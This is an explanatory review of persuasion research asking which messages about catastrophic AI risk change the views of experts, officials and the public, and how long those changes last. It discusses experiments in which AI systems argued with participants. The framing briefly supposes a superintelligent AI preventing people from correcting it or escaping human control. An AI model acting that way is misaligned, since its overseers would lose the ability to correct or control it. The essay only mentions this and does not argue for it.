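# Which messages about catastrophic AI risk change the minds of experts and officials, and for how long

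## What is being asked, and how attitude change is measured

AI catastrophic risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes a very large loss of life or a permanent loss of human control. Human extinction is the extreme case. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. People who take the risk seriously usually argue that nobody can fully inspect what aims an AI system has learned, because companies train these systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. They argue that a superintelligent system whose aims differed from its makers' intentions might prevent people from correcting it, and that weaker systems could still help a small group build a weapon. Some sceptics think superintelligence is far off, some expect engineers to solve problems of control as they arise,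 and some think the subject draws attention away from harms that AI already causes.

Those who accept the claim have tried to persuade the engineers who build AI systems, the executives who decide when to release them and the officials who could regulate them. Which of their messages change minds, and for how long, is a question about attitude change, which social psychologists have studied since before the Second World War. According to *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes*, some early experimenters found that attitudes moved towards the position in the message, others found no change, and others found movement in the opposite direction. Researchers addressed this confusion partly by defining more clearly what an attitude is.

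### Five outcomes

In a 1960 essay, the American psychologist Daniel Katz described an attitude as a predisposition to evaluate something favourably or unfavourably (reprinted in Sereno and Mortensen's *Foundations of Communications Theory*, 1970). An attitude includes both feelings and beliefs, and an opinion is an attitude expressed in words. But a person can hold a belief, such as that AI could kill a great many people, without a settled view of how much this matters or what anyone should do.

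A message about AI risk could affect a state legislator in five ways. Attention is whether she opens it and reads to the end. Belief in the risk is how likely she thinks a catastrophe is, and the message might raise her estimate for this century from 1% to 10%. Priority is how high she ranks the subject among housing, schools and her other business. Support is whether she says, when asked, that she favours a particular measure, such as a bill requiring outside tests of the most powerful models. Action is what she does about the bill, such as sponsoring it, voting for it or looking for co-sponsors.

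Any of the five can change without the others. A legislator may vote for the tests because she worries about fraud, even though she thinks talk of extinction is silly. An engineer may decide that the danger is grave and keep doing the same work. Katz illustrated the gap between attitude and action with two voters, one who goes to the polls whatever the weather and one who votes only if a party worker picks him up by car. A survey that shows rising concern about AI is therefore weak evidence that a law will follow.

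Katz also expected an attitude to be harder to change when it rests on many beliefs rather than one, because it can survive the loss of any one of them. Links to a wider set of values add to the resistance, especially when those values make up the person's self-image. On this account, a researcher with twenty years of published work in machine learning should be harder to persuade than an official who first heard of the subject last month. Sherif and Cantril, in *The Psychology of "Attitudes"*, similarly concluded from experiments on judgment that people adopt someone else's way of judging a situation when the situation is unclear, or when they have no firm or personally important standard of their own. But the official's new view may not last, since the next person to visit may change it again.

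### One message in four versions

Suppose an advocate wants an engineering director at an AI company to support outside safety tests of powerful models before release. The advocate could write the request in at least four ways.

| Kind of appeal | What the advocate relies on | How the request might read |
|---|---|---|
| Rational-argument | Reasons and evidence for a conclusion | "Developers cannot reliably check what aims a trained system has acquired. Outside tests would catch some dangerous failures before release, so they are worth the delay." |
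| Reward-punishment | Gains or losses for the hearer | "Companies that accept outside tests will find it easier to win government contracts. Companies that refuse will face lawsuits after the first serious accident." |
| Ego-involving | The hearer's values, role or sense of who they are | "You became an engineer to build things that people can depend on. Engineers let inspectors look at a bridge before it opens." |
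| Ego-defensive | The hearer's need to protect their self-image | "Most able people in this field put these worries aside, and it was no failing. It is hard for anyone to look squarely at a danger in work they are proud of." |

Despite what its name may suggest, the last appeal is meant to make the director less defensive, either by lowering the threat or by giving him some insight into his own defences.

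The categories come from the idea that people hold attitudes because those attitudes meet needs. Katz credited this idea in part to a 1954 article he wrote with Irving Sarnoff on the motivational bases of attitude change. His 1960 essay lists four needs: to gain rewards and avoid penalties, to protect the ego from unwelcome truths, to express one's values, and to make sense of the world. If an opinion meets different needs in different people, one message will not change it in all of them, and a persuader who does not know which need it meets can hardly predict the result.

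The idea of ego-involvement has a separate source, the 1947 book *The Psychology of Ego-Involvements* by Muzafer Sherif and Hadley Cantril. Bender (1948) explained in a review that the term covers both private advantage and the warm attitudes a person holds as a member of a group. In another review, Young found nothing really new in the book, but he described its thesis that ego-involvements depend on the situation and can change, which bears on persuasion. For example, the same engineer might take a warning as an insult to his profession at a public hearing and as a professional duty among colleagues.

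A wartime radio broadcast suggests how strong such appeals can be. *Ego-Involvement and the Mass Media* (Sherif and Sargent, 1947) draws on the sociologist Robert Merton's study of the radio star Kate Smith, who sold war bonds on air on 21 September 1943, speaking for a minute or two at a time over eighteen hours. Listeners pledged $39 million. About 70% of her material concerned sacrifice or taking part, and one buyer said afterwards that he had been part of the show. Sherif and Sargent add that people whose ego is involved stop being impartial, and play up some facts and gloss over others to protect themselves. An advocate who appeals to an engineer's identity may therefore win the engineer's support or strengthen their opposition.

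Katz described when attitudes that serve each need can change. New information works when a person's existing understanding no longer fits events. For example, nuclear weapons led some British military men who had favoured armaments to change their view of disarmament. Rewards work best when they are clear, close and specific to the behaviour. In Katz's example, a firm's fringe benefits make workers like the firm more but not care more about the job. Similarly, an AI company paid to accept safety tests might come to value the payment but not the tests. Threats need to come with an obvious way out, or people will resent whoever made the threat or avoid the subject. An appeal to values works only if a person feels some discomfort, usually because one of their opinions seems to conflict with their values.

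Katz thought defensive attitudes were hard to change because more information, promised rewards and threatened penalties may all make a defensive person hold the old view more firmly, an effect he compared to a boomerang. He recommended removing the threat, letting people vent their feelings and helping them see their own defences, an approach that he and others tried in experiments on prejudice in the 1950s. He also suggested that apathy about atomic weapons might be a form of defensive withdrawal, an early precedent for the same suspicion about apathy towards AI risk. Advocates can easily abuse this suspicion by dismissing any disagreement as a defence. A researcher who doubts that superintelligence is near may simply have judged the evidence differently.

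Real messages mix the four appeals, and the categories overlap. *The Argumentative Structure Of Some Persuasive Appeal Variations* (2010) makes a strong case that many supposedly different appeals share the form "if you do this, a consequence you care about will follow." Matching a message to a person's type then often amounts to choosing a consequence that person values. For example, "Tests will prevent a disaster" and "tests will prevent a lawsuit" have the same structure but differ in who bears the loss. This weakens any claim that the four appeals trigger four separate mental processes, but the categories can still describe what an advocate presented to people, which is all the comparison of cases requires.

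Herek (1986), who wanted to revive the scheme, wrote that psychologists had largely neglected it. But *Attitude Change* (Wood, 2000), a review of work mostly from 1996 to 1998, again found three central motives behind both change and resistance: concern with the self, with other people and the rewards or punishments they can provide, and with a valid understanding of reality. The ego-involving and ego-defensive appeals both fall under concern with the self.

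### What a study needs before it can show lasting change

The 39 million dollars in bonds that Kate Smith sold does not show how much her appeal increased sales. Some listeners would have bought bonds that month anyway, and people who kept the radio on during a bond drive were probably more willing to buy than people who switched it off. To isolate the effect of a message, researchers need a control group, whose members do not receive the message, to show what would have happened without it. They also need to take a baseline measurement before the message and assign people to the two groups at random, so that both include keen and reluctant people. To learn how long an effect lasts, they need to measure again after a delay, with most of the same people still taking part.

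For example, researchers might ask officials to rate their concern about AI catastrophe from 0 to 100, then brief a randomly chosen half of them.

| Average concern | Briefed officials | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the briefing | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Straight after | 50 | 42 | 8 |
| Two months later | 49 | 46 | 3 |

Persistence is the share of the immediate effect that remains at the later measurement:

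persistence = (difference between the groups at follow-up) ÷ (difference between the groups at once) = 3 ÷ 8 = 37.5%

The briefed officials rose by ten points and kept nine of them, but the control group rose by six points without a briefing, perhaps because of an accident in the news. The briefing therefore largely brought officials early to a view that many of them would have reached anyway. Without the control group, the result would have been reported as 90% persistence.

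If the three-point difference has a margin of error of three points either way, the true persistence could be anywhere from zero to 75%, even if the eight-point figure is exactly right. Two measurements are also not enough to distinguish a slow fade from a sharp drop in the first week followed by a stable remainder, a difference that matters greatly to an advocate. When the immediate effect is close to zero, the percentage is almost meaningless.

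When people drop out between surveys, average opinion can appear to change even if nobody has changed their mind. Suppose that 60 of every 100 briefed officials liked the briefing and averaged 55 points on the first survey, while the other 40 disliked it and averaged 42.5. The average for all 100 is 50. If only the 60 answer the second survey, and their views stay the same, the average rises to 55. Researchers can reduce this error by comparing only people who answered both surveys and by checking whether the briefed and comparison groups lost similar people.

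A demand effect occurs when people change their answers because they have guessed what the researcher hopes to hear. If a speaker spends an hour on extinction and then asks an official how worried she is, she can guess the hoped-for answer and may give it out of politeness. A later survey by a different organisation reduces this problem, as does a record of what she did. Selection bias occurs when the people who take part differ from those who do not. Officials who agree to a briefing on AI are likely to be more curious about it than their colleagues. Random assignment makes the comparison among the volunteers fair, but it does not show how the officials who declined would have reacted.

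Researchers also can't rely only on people's own accounts of what changed their minds. Sherif and Cantril describe a 1936 experiment in which seven people judged how far a point of light moved in a dark room, where a motionless light seems to move. Each sat beside a partner who was secretly working with the experimenter and kept their guesses within a range fixed in advance. The participants' guesses drifted towards that range. The next day, alone, most of them kept even closer to it, yet five of the seven wrote that their partner had not influenced them. The experiment was small, and judging a light is very different from considering AI policy as a minister. Sherif and Cantril also conceded that such judgments lack the feeling in a real attitude. The result is still a reason to measure again later and in private, since an effect can grow after the persuader has left and people can fail to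 notice its source.

The practical obstacle to studying experts and officials is that there are too few of them. If individual answers on the 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, an ordinary comparison of two averages needs about 150 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point difference. Detecting the three points that remain after two months takes about 1,090 people in each group, while the entire British House of Commons has 650 members. A good baseline reduces the number needed, because researchers can compare each person's later answer with their earlier one, but elite groups are still small and busy. No known study randomly assigns all four kinds of appeal to experts or officials and measures the results again months later, so the evidence has to come from cases that each meet some of these conditions.

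### Three kinds of backfire

A message backfires when it changes people's attitudes in the opposite direction from the one intended, compared with people who did not receive it. If briefed officials become less concerned over two months and the control group's concern falls just as much, the briefing did not cause the decline. A message that doesn't change people's attitudes has failed, but it hasn't backfired.

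The plainest form is an average reversal, in which the briefed group ends up less concerned than the control group. A reversal in one subgroup is easier to miss. If four-fifths of an audience move five points towards the message and one-fifth move ten points away, the average still rises by two, and anyone who looks only at the average will count the message as a success. That could be a serious mistake if the one-fifth are the committee chairs. False reversals are also common, because researchers who search twenty subgroups should expect about one to show a reversal by chance at the usual significance threshold. A subgroup reversal is stronger evidence when the researchers named the subgroup before they saw the data.

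In the remaining kind of backfire, a person accepts that AI is dangerous and then does something the advocate did not want. An executive persuaded that superintelligence could overpower any rival may decide that his own company must build it first, and a defence official may draw the same conclusion about her country. Both would count as successes in a survey of belief in the risk, and only a record of their actions would show otherwise. Anyone who asks whether warnings about AI have backfired in the United States has to say which of these results they mean, since evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

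## Which kinds of appeal have lasted in experiments on other subjects

Psychologists have tried to change people's minds about conspiracy theories, the sale of kidneys and myths about the brain, and questioned the same people again weeks or months later. Their experiments give a rough idea of what advocates could expect when the subject is AI. In one well-documented case, people who discussed evidence kept a little over half of the immediate effect after two months. Agreement gained through rewards can disappear as soon as the person who controls the rewards is no longer watching. Tailoring a message to its audience has helped less reliably than many campaigners believe.

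### Why rewarded agreement can vanish

The American social psychologist Herbert Kelman spent much of his career studying the difference between saying something and believing it. He began in the early 1950s with an experiment he later recalled in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006). He gave seventh-grade students a message about comic books that contradicted their opinions, then asked them to write essays on the subject. He pressed one group to support the message and offered them an attractive, certain reward for it, and left another group much freer to choose. The pressured students were more likely to support the message in their essays. But questionnaires before and after showed that the freer students had changed their minds more, even those whose essays rejected the message.

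Kelman went on to distinguish three processes of influence. In compliance, a person goes along with someone to gain a reward, avoid a punishment or win approval. Kelman (1961), in *Processes of Opinion Change*, gave the example of someone who voices only "correct" opinions to avoid losing a government job. That person has learned what to say in a particular setting but may not believe it. In identification, a person adopts a view because it belongs to a relationship or role that forms part of their self-image, as when a young engineer takes on the opinions of colleagues she hopes to resemble. In internalisation, a person accepts a view because its content fits their values.

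Kelman tested the distinction in a 1958 experiment with Black college freshmen, who each heard one of four recorded interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker appeared able to reward or punish the listeners. A second was attractive, by which Kelman meant that listeners would value a continuing relationship with him. A third was credible, meaning expert and trustworthy. The control group heard a speaker with little of any of these qualities. The students then filled in three questionnaires, each under different conditions.

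| Speaker's source of influence | Speaker in mind and able to see the answers | Speaker in mind but unable to see the answers | Speaker neither in mind nor able to see the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and punishments | Change appears | No change appears | No change appears |
| Attractiveness | Change appears | Change appears | No change appears |
| Credibility | Change appears | Change appears | Change appears |

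The results matched Kelman's prediction. They concern when people express a changed opinion, not how many weeks it lasts. People who agree only for a reward have no underlying belief that could fade, so they may keep agreeing just as strongly for years while somebody is watching, then stop within a day once nobody is.

Rewards and penalties are a poor way to change minds, but they can control behaviour for as long as someone maintains them. Suppose that a government department that awards contracts asks the executives of an AI company every six months whether they favour outside safety tests. The executives may keep saying yes only because of who is asking. An anonymous survey by someone with no contracts to award would be a better test of what they think. A regulator may not care what they think, though, if inspectors will keep visiting.

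In the 1958 experiment, Kelman varied the speaker's apparent power, so it is better evidence about who should deliver a message than about what the message should contain. In 1960 he varied the content of a recording that promoted a new programme in science education. One version linked support for the programme with groups the listeners liked and opposition with groups they disliked. Another explained how the programme would serve the value of personal responsibility. Among listeners who heard about personal responsibility, the change in attitude depended less on having the speaker in mind, and the new attitudes were more flexible and carried over more readily to other issues.

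An advocate who speaks to engineers about their profession could make either kind of appeal. "The engineers you admire support these tests" resembles the version about groups, while "you would not release a bridge design that nobody had checked" resembles the version about a value. Both are ego-involving appeals, but Kelman's evidence suggests that the appeal to a value is more likely to influence the engineer when the advocate and the admired colleagues are out of mind. Kelman's three processes match Katz's scheme only approximately, since Kelman wrote that they did not correspond readily to the motives in theories like Katz's.

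Kelman also thought that trustworthiness could depend on having no vested interest. Executives who warn about the AI systems they sell know the subject but have a vested interest, so a sceptical official may hear the warning as an advertisement for how powerful the product is.

### How much of an evidence-based effect survives

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment in which more than two thousand believers in various conspiracy theories discussed their beliefs with an AI system over three rounds. The system answered each person's own reasons with evidence. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (Corbett and Tangen, 2025) reports that belief fell by roughly 20% on average (for example, from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale), and that the effect was still present two months later. Participants also became less inclined to believe other conspiracy theories.

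In later experiments, Costello and colleagues changed the system's instructions to find out what had caused the effect. The effect disappeared when they told the system to persuade without rational arguments or evidence, but remained when they told it to provide facts without trying to persuade. This is good evidence for the rational-argument appeal, at least with people whose belief depends on checkable factual claims.

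Brooklyn Corbett and Jason Tangen, psychologists at the University of Queensland, applied the same method to popular myths about psychology, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains. Their report is a preprint that had not passed peer review. They recruited 375 adults online and asked them to rate 16 statements from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then targeted the myth each person believed most strongly. One randomly chosen group discussed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model made by Anthropic. Another group read a textbook-style passage of similar length about it. The control group talked to the model about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats.

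These are the average ratings among people who answered every survey:

| Group | Before | Straight after | Ten days later | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion of the myth | 91.2 | 52.3 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| Textbook passage | 92.7 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| Unrelated chat (control) | 89.1 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 75.4 |
| Gap between discussion and control | | 33.1 | 27.4 | 18.3 |
| Gap between textbook and control | | 23.2 | 13.9 | 8.9 |

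After two months, about 55% of the discussion's effect remained (18.3 ÷ 33.1), compared with 38% of the textbook passage's (8.9 ÷ 23.2). When Corbett and Tangen adjusted for people's starting beliefs, the two-month gaps were slightly larger, about 20 and 12 points, and both were statistically significant.

The effect shrank mostly because the control group's belief fell by 10 points without any correction. People who had discussed their myth drifted back by only 4.8 points after the first day. One likely reason for the control group's fall is that the researchers picked each person's most extreme rating, and extreme ratings tend to be milder when people give them again. Being asked about the same myth four times may also have prompted some doubt. The control group had also lost 20% of its members by two months, compared with 11% of the discussion group and 8% of the textbook group. Without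 a control group, the researchers would have seen belief fall by 39 points and remain 34 points lower, and could have reported that 88% of the effect persisted.

In Corbett and Tangen's averages, the discussion group was 9.9 points below the textbook group straight after, 13.4 points below at ten days and 9.3 points below at two months. These figures offer little support for their conclusion that the advantage of discussion over the textbook shrank with time. The two-month difference was no longer statistically significant, which makes it less certain but does not show that the advantage had gone. An advocate choosing between a conversation and a leaflet still has some reason to prefer the conversation.

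Participants in the unrelated chat rated their engagement at 81.5 out of 100, almost as high as the 84.9 in the corrective discussion and above the 75.4 for the textbook. Yet their belief in the myth barely moved that day, while the textbook readers changed their minds a good deal. If officials say they found a briefing on AI fascinating, that suggests they paid attention, but it is little evidence that they were persuaded.

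Unlike the conspiracy believers, these participants did not become more sceptical of myths that nobody had discussed with them. Corbett and Tangen suggest that conspiracy theories are connected, so challenging one can weaken the rest, while myths about the brain are isolated errors. But Katz thought that such connections would help each belief survive. Views on AI catastrophe are more like connected beliefs, because they draw on beliefs about how fast AI is improving, how well engineers can control it and how governments would react. A good argument about one of these beliefs might change the others too, or the others might be enough to sustain a person's overall view if that one is lost.

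In a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Durable attitude change using active processing*, Sheen (2025) compared kinds of argument over a longer period. Sheen had 632 Americans either talk to an AI system that argued for a legal market in kidneys or, in the control group, write a paragraph about their own view. The AI system only delivered the arguments, so the results are not evidence about attitudes to AI. Its arguments appealed to the good of society, to moral duty, to emotion or to a story. All four kinds changed people's views straight away, and none was clearly more effective than the others. On a nine-point scale, the two rational kinds (the good of society and moral duty) produced an average shift of 0.55 points, and the emotional and narrative kinds 0.58.

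The thesis claims that the combined effect lasted eighteen weeks, and that only stories still worked at seven. Both claims are based on comparing people's answers with their own earlier ones. Compared with the control group, the effect was 0.42 standard deviations immediately, 0.26 after a week, 0.14 after seven weeks and 0.13 after eighteen. The last two figures are about a third of the initial effect, but neither was statistically distinguishable from zero, and only 350 people were still answering by eighteen weeks. The evidence that stories last longer is also weak, because the five groups did not differ reliably in how much they had changed by week seven. The experiment can show that several kinds of argument have an immediate effect, but too few people remained to determine which of them last.

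### Lowering defences

People may reject evidence to protect their self-image. In 1956 Katz, Irving Sarnoff and Charles McClintock compared factual information with material meant to give people insight into their own defences. They analysed the results by how defensive each person was, which can show whether information backfires among the most defensive people, as Katz expected. But a single experiment on prejudice would be weak grounds for telling a sceptical engineer that he is being defensive.

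The theory behind the appeal has other support. *When Beliefs Yield* presents results suggesting that people resist persuasion, and interpret evidence as favouring what they already think, partly to maintain their identity. An advocate could act on this without telling people why they resist, for example by making it easy for a researcher to change her mind without admitting that her earlier work was a mistake.

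People can also keep a new attitude after a conversation that contains little evidence. In a field experiment that the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla published in 2016, canvassers in Miami talked to voters on their doorsteps about transgender people for around ten minutes. They asked the voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. Three months later, these voters were still less prejudiced than a control group who had talked to canvassers about recycling. The method depends on voters recognising someone else's experience in their own. Hardly anyone has a memory that resembles losing control of a superintelligent system, although an official might well remember a disaster that her department failed to prevent.

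In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) compared four approaches, including motivational interviewing, a counselling technique in which the interviewer helps people find their own reasons to change instead of supplying them. Psychologists developed it partly because people tend to argue back against unwelcome information. Argyle and colleagues expected it to be the most persuasive of the four. It moved people towards the other side's position, but they found no clear evidence that it moved people further than one ordinary written argument.

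### Matching the message to the hearer

Katz's theory implies that a message should work better when it matches the need an opinion serves. In the standard example, from advertising, people who adjust their behaviour to suit those around them respond more to adverts about image, while people who do this less respond more to adverts about product quality. In 2022 Keven Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues combined 702 tests of messages matched to people's motives in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments. On average, matching made messages more persuasive.

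By contrast, Argyle and colleagues found that neither tailoring nor conversation changed attitudes significantly more than a generic message did. They recruited 1,862 Americans for an experiment on immigration and 1,819 for one on whether schoolteachers should express personal views in class. The AI model GPT-4 argued against each participant's position using a single generic message, a single message tailored to that participant's traits and beliefs, a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly, or motivational interviewing. The four approaches shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points on average, and the experiments were large enough to detect differences of two points or more.

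These findings conflict less than they seem to. Argyle and colleagues knew people's age, party and opinions, but these do not show which need an opinion serves. They also checked that all four approaches made similar arguments, so that differences in content would not distort the comparison. This left little room for the tailored message to offer one person a reason about safety and another a reason about money. Another explanation is that a message matched to someone's motives may persuade better than one that clashes with them, but no better than a strong argument of general interest.

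Sheen also tested whether people were more receptive to arguments that matched how they made decisions. People who said they decided rationally were not significantly more receptive to the rational arguments (correlation 0.10), and people who relied on intuition were no more receptive to emotion or stories (−0.04).

This evidence suggests that an advocate with limited time would do better to write one good argument before producing twenty tailored ones. Tailoring is more promising when she knows what the listener cares about, as she might after several meetings with a minister. Guessing from a job title is riskier, since a defence official may care more about accidents than about rival powers.

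### From opinion to action

Nearly all of these experiments measured only opinions, but *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also measured actions. In two experiments with a total of 14,779 British adults, AI models spent about seven minutes trying to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects that included nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Compared with participants who had talked to an AI model about a neutral topic, those in the persuasive conversations were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the other.

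The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The second experiment compared eight strategies, and the one that relied on information about the issue was among the best at raising support for the petition but the worst at getting people to sign it, though it still increased signing by 16.2 points. A strategy that combined all the others, and so could draw on emotion, the person's identity and concrete plans for when and how to act, increased signing the most, by 23.7 points.

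The researchers found no correlation between a strategy's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing, but they could easily have missed a moderate one. The first experiment compared only 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation, so a correlation would need to exceed about 0.5 to be statistically significant. The second compared only eight strategies, which raised that threshold to about 0.7.

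Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the increase in signing came mainly from people who already supported it. Similarly, a legislator who has worried about AI for a year may need a draft bill and a committee hearing date more than another lecture on the danger. A briefing could therefore lead to new laws without changing anyone's mind, and researchers who surveyed only attitudes would conclude that it had failed.

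Hackenburg and colleagues recorded signatures straight after the conversation, so their results do not show whether people would have signed a week later. Kelman's work is also a reason for caution here, because some of the paid participants may have signed only out of compliance. But a signature is harder to take back than a survey answer, and people only have to agree once to sign a petition.

### When the hearer is an expert or an official

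The participants in these experiments were schoolchildren, students, voters at home and adults paid to take online surveys. None were experts or officials asked about their own work, and few had anything to lose by changing their minds.

Corbett and Tangen also corrected beliefs that researchers know to be false, and a participant who doubted the correction about the brain could look it up. There is no settled answer to look up on whether a superintelligent system will escape human control. Able researchers disagree, and an expert can answer each piece of evidence with another. The success of factual correction is therefore a better guide to changing minds about a narrow claim, such as whether an AI model deceived its testers in a particular experiment, than about the probability of catastrophe.

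Even trained professionals can hold on to mistaken beliefs about their own field. Corbett and Tangen cite surveys in which over 90% of teachers believed that pupils learn best when lessons suit their "learning styles", despite extensive research showing no benefit. They also note that many practising psychologists still use tests without scientific support. These professionals have built lessons and careers around such ideas, much as an AI researcher may have built a career on the assumption that the work is safe. The surveys do not measure how experts would respond if someone patiently went through the evidence with them.

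Corbett and Tangen found that, after adjusting for group, participants more familiar with AI lowered their belief in the myths slightly less. This pattern did not differ reliably between the groups, including the one that received no correction, so it is poor evidence that people who know AI are harder to persuade. The myths were also about psychology, not AI.

Officials can also ignore a message more easily than the participants in the online experiments, who had agreed to read or talk and were mostly paid for it. A legislator can delete the email, and a minister can send an assistant to the briefing. Nobody tried afterwards to persuade the participants that they used only 10% of their brains, but an official who has heard a warning about AI may hear from a company lobbyist the next morning. This could make the effect fade faster than it did in Queensland. News of an accident could also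 renew it, which doesn't happen with myths about the brain.

The largest difference may be how much people have to give up to act on a new belief. The British participants gave a signature, a few minutes of effort or some pence from a bonus. An engineer who comes to believe that her company's work could kill many people may have to argue with her manager, give up shares or resign, and she can avoid this by deciding that the argument that convinced her was wrong.

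## Randomised tests of AI-risk messages on the public

Several researchers have given people different messages about AI risk and compared their views afterwards. The participants were ordinary adults, many of them paid a little to answer online surveys, so the results do not show how an AI engineer or a minister would react. Reading about catastrophe for a few minutes made participants rate the risk somewhat higher, and did not reliably make them worry less about other harms from AI. The most effective message varied with whether the researchers asked about belief in the risk, support for a policy or willingness to act. Nobody appears to have checked whether the effects lasted.

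### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

*Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors of *Nature*, who in 2023 urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics who agree argue that the public and governments have limited attention, so time spent on extinction comes at the expense of biased software, false information and lost jobs. Some add that talk of a speculative danger suits technology companies because it draws attention away from what their products do now. If the critics are right, warning a legislator about extinction could make her less willing to act on harms her voters already report.

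Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Except for a control group that saw no headlines, participants saw five headlines, each with the opening lines of an article. One group read only about catastrophe, another only about present dangers, and another only about the benefits of AI. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the quality of writing the same across groups.

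In February, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question mixed up two things, so they also asked how likely each harm was within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened. If talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, those who read about catastrophe should rate those harms lower than the control group does.

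| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Change after headlines about catastrophe | Significant after adjustment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | No |
| Capability (1 to 10) | June | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | No |
| Impact (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | Narrowly not (p = 0.051) |
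| Impact (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | No |

The adjustment allows for chance findings among the 69 hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi had registered in advance.

Six of the seven changes go against the distraction claim, though most are too small to distinguish from zero. The exception is the drop in perceived impact in May. In June, with more participants, Hoes and Gilardi found a slight rise. Their p-value implies a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the one in May is unlikely. But the June experiment included only Americans, while half the May participants were British, so a real drop in Britain remains possible.

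The headlines did increase belief in the risk. Ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe rose by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June, about a sixteenth of the scale's length. The June rise of 0.31 points on the ten-point scale was not significant after adjustment. People still thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

An important weakness of these ratings as a test of the critics' fear is that participants can raise both, while a minister with room for one AI bill has to choose. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes cautiously concluded that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems. Advocates can reasonably expect that mentioning extinction will not make listeners dismiss other harms, but the ratings don't show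 whether it would keep those harms off a government's agenda.

### Fear, hope and a believable remedy

Johanna varied the emotional tone of the message in an experiment for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, and later summarised the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by escaping control. The fearful article covered only the dangers, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

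The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one. Among readers of the fearful article, 9% called the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who called it extremely low was a third of the control group's. But readers found the fearful article less credible, which seems to have reduced its effect.

Readers of each of the three articles were more likely than the control group to support a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that hope works best. With about 300 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 standard deviations and could easily have missed a smaller advantage for hope.

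The hopeful article's advantage, if it is real, seems to have come from readers finding it more credible and thinking that regulation would work. Hopeful feelings don't seem to explain it, since people who felt more afraid were also more likely to favour regulation. The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development, and people who felt hopeful were less inclined to support a pause.

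A theory of fear appeals suggests why it might matter so much whether people think regulation would work. The American communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992 that people who receive a frightening message first judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems slight, they lose interest. If it seems serious, they judge whether there is a remedy that works and that they could carry out. Those who believe there is try to reduce the danger. The others try to reduce their fear instead, for example by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them. On this account, a legislator may avoid the subject if an email only describes human extinction, and attaching a short draft bill could make her more likely to act. Katz's advice that a threat needs an obvious way out follows similar reasoning.

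Johanna's results fit only part of Witte's model. Under the model, an article that describes only dangers should lead at least some readers to avoid the subject, but readers of this one were slightly more likely than the control group to say that they would look for more information and start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months. The survey may have contributed to this increase, because its question about a pause suggested a remedy to people who had just read about a catastrophe. A proper test would need four articles, pairing a strong or mild threat with a workable remedy or none.

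The differences from the control group are better established than the explanation that feelings and credibility caused them. Johanna assigned the articles at random but could not do the same with emotions, so people who already worried about AI may have felt more fear while reading and favoured regulation anyway. Each tone appeared in only one article, so another feature of the writing could have caused the difference, as one reader of the forum post pointed out. Johanna also warned that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

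### Jobs and children against extinction

Some campaigners prefer to leave extinction out of their public messages. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people respond better to dangers that resemble their own experience. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 American adults to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. Jobs had the highest average score, children also did well, and existential risk came last.

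This procedure measures which messages people prefer, not whether the messages persuade them. It had no control group and did not measure opinions before and after people saw the messages, so nobody can tell from the scores whether any message changed anyone's mind. Suppose a message about jobs raises support for regulation from 70% to 71%, because nearly everyone has heard it before, while a message about extinction raises it from 70% to 76%. Most people might still call the jobs message more compelling, because it expresses a worry they already have.

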